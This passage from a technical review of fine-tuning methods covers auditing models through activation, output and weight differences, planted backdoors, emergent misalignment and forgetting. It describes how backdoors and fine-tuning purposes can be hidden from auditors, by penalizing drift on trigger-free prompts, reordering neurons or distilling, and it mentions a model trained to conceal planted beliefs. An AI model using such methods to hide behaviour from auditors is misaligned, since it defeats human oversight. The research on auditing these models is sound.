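Most of this evidence concerns full fine-tuning or published chat models. Researchers have measured LoRA's effects by layer and with autoencoder features, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* extends the feature approach to reinforcement learning. The evidence on prefixes is mainly Wang and colleagues' CKA scores at one layer, plus a few attention maps and an analysis of the final layer's attention outputs. The blog post on Gemma compared a soft prompt's features with those of a written instruction but did not track drift from the base model across layers. Xu and colleagues' observation about untrained neurons covers neuron-level training. None of these studies measured masks over scattered weights. A fair comparison would train all the methods on the same model to the same task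 performance, then measure activations at the content positions in every layer, with an untrained prefix as a control.

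## Recovering the training subject from activation differences

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this shift often reveals the subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs both the base and fine-tuned models, but not the training data or a prompt that brings out the new behaviour.

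### How the lens works

The lens measures the mean shift between the two models, separately at each of the first few positions:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 texts from a general pretraining collection, and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
2. At each of the five positions $j$, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the $N$ texts:

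$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big).$$

3. Translate each of the five vectors into a list of tokens.
4. Add a multiple of each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every position while it answers ordinary chat prompts, and read what comes out. Researchers call this steering.

For the third step, Minder and colleagues used the logit lens and Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats unrelated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. It replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and records which tokens the model predicts next. The repetition makes the model more likely to output a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. InSPEcT, the method Ramati and colleagues used to describe soft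 prompts, inserts hidden vectors in much the same way.

Patchscope and steering both depend on how much the activation difference is scaled. For Patchscope, a language model picks the most coherent set of tokens from 30 scales. For steering, a search finds the largest scale at which at least eight of ten answers still make sense. Picking the most coherent of 30 sets could make noise look meaningful, but Patchscope found far fewer relevant tokens in either model's average activations alone than in the difference between them.

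One of the tested models had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its list of tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

### A test on 33 altered models

Researchers often plant a known behaviour in a model to study it, and call the result a model organism. Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five sets of false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Another six gave hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and the last was the model with the preference for cats. At the best position,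 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the type of organism and the model.

An agent based on GPT-5 received this information and was asked to describe the training aim, to test whether the information helps an auditor. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Agents without the lens received ordinary answers to the same 20 chat prompts used for steering. Another model, which knew the true aim, graded each description from 1 to 5.

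| Agent | Queries allowed | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or higher) | Details identified (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To reach grade 2 on a false fact, the agent only had to name the rough topic. For harmful advice, "medicine" was enough, even if the agent did not notice that the advice was bad. With the lens and no queries, the agent detected harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of those six models. The 91% therefore measures how often the agent found the subject of the training, whether or not it noticed what was wrong.

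The lens still gives a large advantage over fifty queries without it, and the agent does not have to be particularly capable. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the agent identified the broad aim for 97% of the models with the lens and five queries, but for only 12% with fifty queries and no lens.

An auditor may not know which version of a model someone started from. Minder and colleagues therefore also compared some altered chat models with the pretrained models that preceded chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training as well as the planted fact. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades hardly changed.

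### Why training leaves a constant shift

The proposed explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant bias towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and the training data contains no other text on which that bias would raise the loss. The trained caches that Laguna and colleagues tested interfered with unrelated questions for a similar reason.

Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the shift. At the middle layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's and left the rest of the activation alone:

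$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

If the shift is a form of overfitting, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift direction with the base model's should raise the loss on the training documents and lower it on other text. In all three models, each with three sets of false facts, the loss on the training documents rose clearly. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models. It rose slightly for Gemma 3 1B, but replacing activations along other directions, taken from differences between random pairs of activations, raised Gemma's loss about as much. Gemma's activations had moved so far from the base model's that mixing the two along almost any direction did damage.

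This is good causal evidence that the direction helps the model predict its training documents. It does not show that the direction stores the false fact itself, because steering the model towards the documents' topic and style would also lower the loss.

The lens also relies on unrelated text showing the same activation shift as the training text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts after narrow fine-tuning.

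### Diluting the training data

If uniform training data cause the shift, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged above grade 2, and with 80,000, steered output was hardly more like the training documents than unsteered output. Qwen3 1.7B still produced some relevant tokens.

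Dilution also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace had already disappeared with the first 4,000 samples, and much smaller in the other two models.

Mixing in ordinary conversations was less effective for models trained on harmful advice. It weakened the trace, but agents with the lens still did better than agents with fifty queries. The models also kept giving misaligned answers, only slightly less often for some kinds of advice, so a weaker trace did not show that the training had done less harm.

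Later work found dilution less reliable. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 altered versions of two models with about a billion parameters each. The planted quirks were harmless, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted each run so that all versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

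The two studies disagree less than they appear to from these numbers. The eight comparisons used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Dilution did tend to lower the scores from the logit lens, one of the tools Minder and colleagues used, though many of those scores were too low to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues also held the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas dilution in the earlier experiments weakened the learning as well as the trace.

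Distillation hid the quirks better than direct training did. Szablewski and colleagues trained fresh models on answers written by the altered ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these student models and 41.1% of the time in directly trained ones, even though both groups showed it equally often. The researchers suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in the model, whereas in a student's training data the quirk appears only within another model's normal answers. Someone who wanted to hide the purpose of a fine-tune could use the same method with little effort.

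The lens reveals little about broad training. When Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their pretrained versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training. Three models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images showed faint traces, but an agent with the lens and no queries still described the training better than an agent with fifty queries and no lens. How readable a fine-tune is seems to depend more on how uniform its data is than on how much the model changes, since chat training changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a few false facts about cakes does.

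### Training methods covered by the test

Minder and colleagues write that most of the models they investigated used LoRA, but do not list the method for each one. When they retrained three small models with full fine-tuning on three of the false-fact sets, the trace was slightly stronger than with LoRA. In Gemma 3 1B it was so strong that they found relevant tokens by applying Patchscope to the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the base model's.

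None of the models studied used soft prompts, prefixes or masks over selected neurons, so the result has not been shown for those methods. Soft prompts and prefixes may well leave a trace, since training on narrow data does not penalize a constant shift. To look for it, an auditor would have to align the content positions of the two models and subtract the effect of an untrained prefix. A neuron-level adapter might leave a smaller trace if its neurons are inactive on ordinary text.

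### Adapters with a single direction

A LoRA adapter of rank one is the simplest case for this kind of analysis. It adds the product of two vectors, $ba^{\top}$, to a weight matrix, so the matrix's output for an input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta Wx=(a\cdot x)\,b.$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs the adapter responds to and how strongly, and $b$ is the direction it adds. An auditor who could put both into words would have a description of the whole change.

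*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tries this on adapters with a planted trigger, such as a numerical code at the end of a sentence, and a planted response. Each adapter changes a single up-projection matrix in layer 42 and has 5,120 + 17,408 = 22,528 parameters. Merging it would alter up to 89 million weights. Its effect on the layer's output is

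$$\Delta h=(a\cdot x)\,W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the gate's activation function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The study looks for the trigger in $a$ and for the response in $W_{\text{down}}b$. The second is an approximation, because the gate weights the entries of $b$ differently for each input. Reversing the signs of both vectors leaves the adapter unchanged, so the study tries both signs and keeps the one that recovers the planted answer better. A real auditor does not know the answer and would have to consider both.

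Researchers have also used rank-one adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses an earlier set-up that produces the effect with one rank-one adapter, and compares it with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. LoRA usually multiplies its update by a constant $\alpha$ divided by the rank. In this study, the multiplier is 256 for the single adapter and 2 for the larger ones, so the single adapter can have a large effect along its one direction despite having very few parameters.

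Adding a single direction to a model's activations can also cause harmful behaviour, without any change to the weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes mean-difference vectors from fine-tuned models and uses them in this way. Moderate steering strengths caused the most misalignment. Adding the vectors at layers 24 and 25 of Qwen3.5 27B caused almost none. The study describes the harmful part of the vectors as approximately low-rank, but misalignment kept rising as more dimensions were retained, so the first few did not contain the whole effect.

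Fine-tuning on harmful data does not always move a model along one common direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 32 made the model broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning did not. The cosine similarity between the activation drift and a direction associated with misalignment was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Even for LoRA at rank 1, only about 3% of the drift's squared length lay along that direction. The result comes from one model, and other full fine-tuning settings might change it, since LoRA's effect depended on rank and learning rate.

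These directions are also hard to label. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes one by averaging the activation difference between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. According to the paper, the result may also reflect differences in the answers' content or style. Similarly, the vectors from the lens could contain a document's format along with its subject.

### Auditing a model that someone else fine-tuned

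Model diffing compares a model with its predecessor to find out what changed. It suits an open-weight model that a third party has adapted, because the base model is usually public. Szablewski and colleagues found that both activation oracles and the logit lens generally worked better on the difference between two models than on the altered model alone.

The simplest newer tool compares the models' outputs instead of their activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and finds, at each position, the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. On models trained on false facts, the most frequent tokens were more relevant than those from the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution, and agents that used them received higher grades.

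They also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The top tokens matched at least a third of them, including "chocolate" for a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them. But the researchers already had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some of the tokens, such as "math" and "Tech", are very general. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know what to ask about, but not what the model does with it. The results also depended on the choice of text, and a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

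Both methods depend on the trace that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations on ordinary text, and someone who knows this can remove it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B, so that a secret trigger in the prompt switched on a hidden behaviour. In some versions they also penalized the model during training for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger, which made the backdoors much harder to find with either method.

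Comparing the weights still worked. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the main directions that the weight difference writes into the residual stream and translated them into tokens. With their best translation method, a word that named the backdoor ranked among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. But reordering a layer's hidden neurons, which leaves the output unchanged, hid the backdoor from weight comparison, as did training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. Neither change hid it from activation and output comparisons, but no single method withstood both these changes and the evasion that defeated those comparisons.

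The second blind spot matters for sparse methods such as NeST, which trains only matrices of this kind. For a soft prompt or prefix, an auditor would have to examine the trained vectors or compare activations and outputs.

A relevant word in the list does not prove that a backdoor exists. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One trigger-detection method ranked the trigger just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that the trigger was in the training data, and only a test of the model's behaviour could show whether it had any effect.

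Some newer tools come closer to such a test, but the auditor must already suspect something. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's features on suspicious and neutral prompts. For three small LoRA adapters with hidden aims, such as promoting an invented brand of mousse, the features that differed most were often directly about the aim. But the suspicious prompts were ones on which the model already showed the behaviour.

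*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses sparse training to audit models. It fine-tunes 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a behaviour to find out whether the model already had a hidden tendency towards it. This distinguished models with a planted behaviour from controls without it, which two common prompting attacks had failed to do. It also distinguished seven altered models made by other researchers from the original Qwen3 14B. The auditor still has to choose which behaviour to train on, but a list of tokens from the lens or from output comparison could suggest candidates.

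## Whether small changes limit forgetting and side effects

A fine-tuning change is removable if an operator can take it away and get the base model back, and contained if it leaves unrelated behaviour alone while it is in place. Papers on sparse fine-tuning often suggest that changing only a small part of a model will leave the rest of its behaviour alone, which confuses these two properties. Lester and colleagues, for example, argue that freezing the weights keeps training from altering a model's general understanding of language.

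### Removing a change and containing it

Soft prompts and prefixes can be removed completely. Li and Liang suggest that a service could use this to protect privacy by training a separate prefix for each user, only on that user's data. Deleting the prefix then removes the user from the system, and the shared model never changes. Masked training is nearly as easy to undo if the operator keeps the original values of the changed weights.

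Being able to remove a prefix does not limit what it does while it is loaded. It can alter the answer to any question, as the trained caches of Laguna and colleagues did with general-knowledge questions. An operator who loads each prefix only for its own task avoids forgetting altogether. But someone who wants one model to do the new task and everything else at the same time needs a prefix that affects only the new task.

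### Early tests on unfamiliar subjects

The first evidence that small changes limit side effects came from tests on subjects missing from the training data. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 to describe tables from nine subject areas of WebNLG, then tested it on those nine and five others. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Model | Method | Familiar subjects | Unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
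| GPT-2 medium | Top two layers only | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | Bottleneck adapter, 3% | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | Prefix, 0.1% | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 large | Full fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 large | Prefix | 63.4 | 47.7 |

The prefix's lead on unfamiliar subjects is 17.9 points on the medium model but only 4.6 on the large one. Training only the top two of 24 layers (second row) changes about 7% of the weights, yet it did worse on unfamiliar subjects than training all of them. Of the results in the table, this one fits worst with the idea that changing fewer weights is safer. The methods that did well here kept every original weight frozen and added new parameters, but Li and Liang leave open why they did well.

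The effect on summarization was in the same direction but smaller. With BART trained on news articles and tested on sports articles, prefix tuning scored a ROUGE-L of 31.51 and full fine-tuning scored 30.26. When the test articles were news from other sections, such as health, prefix tuning scored 31.47 and full fine-tuning scored 31.15.

Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using either prompt tuning or full fine-tuning, then tested it on six other question-answering datasets. The two methods scored about the same on SQuAD. On questions from school textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3, a gap of 12.5 points. On the other five datasets, the soft prompt ranged from 1.2 points better than full fine-tuning to 1.8 points worse, and averaged 0.1 points worse. In a second test, they trained the model to spot duplicate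 questions on the website Quora and tested it on spotting paraphrases in news articles. The soft prompt was 3.2 points more accurate than full fine-tuning, and 0.5 points more accurate when they swapped the training and test datasets.

These tests all measure how well a new skill carries over to other material. Forgetting usually means losing abilities the model had before, which none of the tests measures.

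### Learning facts without losing old ones

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting directly in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model has 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. In one layer, a table of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value, replaces the feed-forward network. For every token, each of four heads finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the current activation and mixes their values. This is much like attention, but the keys and values are weights, so training can change them.

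Only the values of a few slots change at each training step. To choose them, Lin and colleagues borrow a formula from document search that favours words common in one document but rare elsewhere. If the current batch uses slot $i$ a total of $c(i)$ times, and $n_i$ of $|B|$ background batches use it at all, its score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}.$$

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, however often the new text uses it. The logarithm is 4.6 for a slot that nine batches use. The method therefore does not update the slots that the model needs for grammar and general knowledge.

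The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Each batch consisted of paraphrases of a single fact, and the sparse method trained 500 slots at each step. The F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

Some details complicate the comparison. The ordinary model's starting score on NaturalQuestions was apparently about 0.14 out of 1, so a loss of 89% is a drop of about 0.12. The sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW, although Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when every method used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning and LoRA scored 0.65 and 0.58 on the new facts at their best settings for learning, while the sparse method scored above 0.7.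 The memory model also had a different architecture from the ordinary model before fine-tuning.

Comparisons within the memory model avoid that last problem and are the best evidence in the paper. Fully fine-tuning the memory model caused far more forgetting than training selected slots. Training every slot that a batch used also caused more forgetting. So did training the same number of slots chosen by how often the batch used them, without correcting for their use in background text, even though the model learned about as much. Training fewer slots therefore helps, but the choice of slots also matters, and it depends on having text that represents what the model should keep. When Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions as background text, forgetting increased significantly.

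The total change also isn't necessarily small. A thousand steps that each update 500 slots could change up to half of the table, depending on how often the selections overlap.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the method by adding memory layers to models pretrained without them. It reports that sparse training caused little forgetting, while the fully fine-tuned model learned little and became much worse at school mathematics. Full fine-tuning is a weak baseline here because it failed at its own task, so the comparison is better evidence that the method works than of how large its advantage is.

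### Abilities that share neurons

Neuron-level training should have few side effects on other abilities if different abilities use different neurons. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tested this with programming languages in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, and kept those whose score for one language was at least 1.5 times their score for any other.

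They then fine-tuned the model on one language at a time and measured how many programming problems it solved in all five. According to the paper, the method trains the modules that contain the selected neurons. But the reported parameter counts, from 0.03% to 0.48% of the model, match two vectors of 4,096 weights per selected neuron. Training only those weights would be a much more local change.

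On the languages not being trained, performance fell by 2.6% on average with neuron-guided training and by 7.0% with LoRA. These are relative changes, and the absolute gap is about two percentage points. All the scores are multiples of two points, which suggests 50 problems per language, so the average difference is about one problem. Neuron-guided training also did not fully prevent side effects. Training on Python raised the Python score from 36% to 46% but lowered the Go score from 48% to 38%, while LoRA lowered the Go score to 34%.

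Neuron-guided training sometimes learned less as well. When used to train the model on JavaScript, it raised the share of JavaScript problems solved from 38% to 44%, while LoRA raised it to 52%. A method that learns less will usually forget less, so a fair comparison has to match the methods' performance on the new task. The study also has no control that trains randomly chosen neurons.

An experiment without training helps explain the side effects. When Yin and colleagues set the 4,656 Python neurons to zero, the share of problems solved on another benchmark fell from 46% to 8% for Python, but also from 41% to 9% for JavaScript. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered the JavaScript share only to 37%. In the larger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript. Two abilities can therefore share neurons in one model but not in another, and labelling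 a neuron "Python" doesn't show whether other abilities also depend on it.

Other side effects are harder to notice because few people would test for them. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that support knowledge of many cultures. These made up less than 1% of all neurons. Suppressing them lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but left general language understanding largely intact. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on ordinary language benchmarks unrelated to culture. Cultural understanding could suffer more when the trained modules contained many of these neurons, so a small update in such a module might do more harm than a larger one elsewhere.

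### Robot models

Robot-control models provide a sharper test because training on one narrow task can ruin performance on others. In *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained the π0 model on a single simulated task that it completed only 25% of the time. They then measured its success on 20 other tasks, 10 that involved handling different objects and 10 that involved reaching different goals.

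| Training | New task | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Average of the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| Supervised, all weights | 90% | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| Supervised, LoRA | 90% | 10% | 38% | 24% |
| Supervised, half old data | 90% | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Conservative supervised | 90% | 32% | 35% | 34% |
| PPO without clipping | 87% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| PPO with clipping | 95% | 45% | 32% | 39% |

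LoRA kept almost all the model's ability on the goal tasks but lost most of it on the object tasks. Testing only one group of tasks would have led to the wrong conclusion.

The conservative method does not restrict which weights can change. It multiplies the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on each example by a weight

$$\omega=e^{-\mathcal{L}/\tau},$$

which training treats as a constant. An example with a loss equal to $\tau$ counts for 37% of its normal value, and one with three times that loss for 5%. Early in training, the model therefore learns mostly from demonstrations close to what it already does. The temperature $\tau$ rises over time until all examples count almost equally. The paper argues that the weighting reduces an estimate of the damage from each update by a factor of $\omega^2$. That argument fits plain gradient descent better than the Adam optimizer used in the experiments, because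 Adam largely cancels any scaling common to all gradients. The relative weighting of easy and hard examples remains and may explain the benefit.

On some models, the method performs worse on the new task than ordinary supervised training does. On GR00T, another robot model, it reached 63% success on the new task, compared with 70% for ordinary supervised training, but retained 59% success on the other tasks, compared with 49%.

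PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its earlier value in one round of updates. With clipping, about 15% of the weights changed by more than 0.1% of their value, compared with 30% in supervised training. The robot study describes this as a correlation between sparsity and retention. It cannot show that sparsity protected the old skills, because clipping limits changes in both the weights and the model's actions.

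### The distance the outputs move

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that changes in a model's outputs predict forgetting much better than changes in its weights. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

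The predictor they propose is the average KL divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the base model gives them probabilities of 45% and 5%, with 50% for everything else. One trained model raises them to 88.2% and 9.8%, which keeps their ratio, while another gives them 9.8% and 88.2%. Both models are right 98% of the time, but their divergences from the base model are 1.27 and 2.15. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind because it makes the model's own correct answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever answer the data contain.

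Shenfeld and colleagues tested many possible predictors of forgetting in a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, checking how well it still recognized clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language-model experiments, the divergence explained 71%.

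An intervention on the digit task strengthens the case made by these correlations. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When they repeated training in float32, the models performed identically, but their weight changes were no longer sparse. The sparsity measured in bfloat16 therefore cannot be what protected the old abilities in those runs.

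Shenfeld and colleagues did not test masks, soft prompts or neuron-level adapters in their main experiments, so their results do not refute methods that impose sparsity. If their rule carries over, two methods that produce the same outputs on the new task should forget roughly the same amount, however many weights each changed. A mask would then help only by making the model's outputs less likely to differ greatly from the original model's.

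The rule may not carry over completely. A soft prompt that an operator loads only for its own task can change the outputs on that task as much as training requires without causing any forgetting on other tasks. A memory slot that ordinary text rarely uses works a little like that, because the model retrieves it mainly when the new subject comes up. Lin and colleagues found that two selections of equal size gave similar learning but different amounts of forgetting. This would count against the rule if the divergence on the new task was also similar, but they did not report the divergence. Measuring it for several masks trained to the same accuracy would take few resources and would help test the rule.

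The robot results also complicate the explanation from Shenfeld and colleagues, who attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own outputs. PPO without clipping also trained the model on the robot's own attempts, yet it caused even more forgetting than supervised training. The model's outputs may still have moved far from those of the original model, in which case the divergence could still predict the forgetting.

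### Merging sparsely updated models

If sparse changes were well contained, one might expect them to combine easily. Merging takes two models fine-tuned from the same base $\theta_0$ and adds their weight differences $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ back to it, for example as an average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\tfrac12(\delta_1+\delta_2).$$

*Sparsity Curse* tested this on 7-billion-parameter models with school mathematics problems. Merging two supervised models gave better accuracy than the originals' average with every standard method tried. Merging two models trained with reinforcement learning gave worse accuracy every time, even though their updates were much sparser.

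The study found that the two reinforcement-learning updates were nearly orthogonal in every layer, with a cosine similarity close to zero. It concludes that separate runs find different "shortcuts" that are lost when the updates are combined. This is consistent with the evidence that separate runs tend to change the same weights, because two runs can move those weights in unrelated directions, so that about half the shared changes have opposite signs.

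Unrelated vectors with billions of entries are also expected to be nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality does not by itself explain the failure. A simpler explanation is that averaging moves a model back towards the base. If two updates are orthogonal and equally long, their average is 71% as long as either one and includes each at half strength. That would weaken what two good reinforcement-learning models had learned. The two supervised models already had low accuracy, so moving back towards the base could have repaired some damage. Scaling the merged update back up, or halving each model's update without merging, would help to separate the two explanations.

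*Sparsity Curse* proposes a merging method that uses Fisher information to decide which update to keep where two conflict, then rescales the result. The paper reports much better results than standard merging. An operator still cannot assume that two sparse updates will work together because each works separately, since activations combine the effects of both whether or not the changed weights overlap.

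### Safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* compared LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and its variant P-tuning on four families of instruction-tuned models. LoRA and IA3 tended to improve safety scores. The two prompt methods generally lowered them, even though they leave every weight unchanged, and also did more damage on tests of fairness.

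The ranking may not hold everywhere, since the results depended strongly on the base model. Llama's safety stayed fairly stable, while Gemma's declined most. Soft prompts are also sensitive to training settings, and a badly trained one could disturb refusals as well as other behaviour. An operator can restore the original safety behaviour by removing the prompt, but users are exposed to the weakened model while the prompt is loaded.

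Safety training that changes few weights also has side effects. NeST made models worse at science questions, and the attempt to reduce sycophancy in Gemma increased it on politics, even though the researchers had chosen the units for their connection to the target behaviour.
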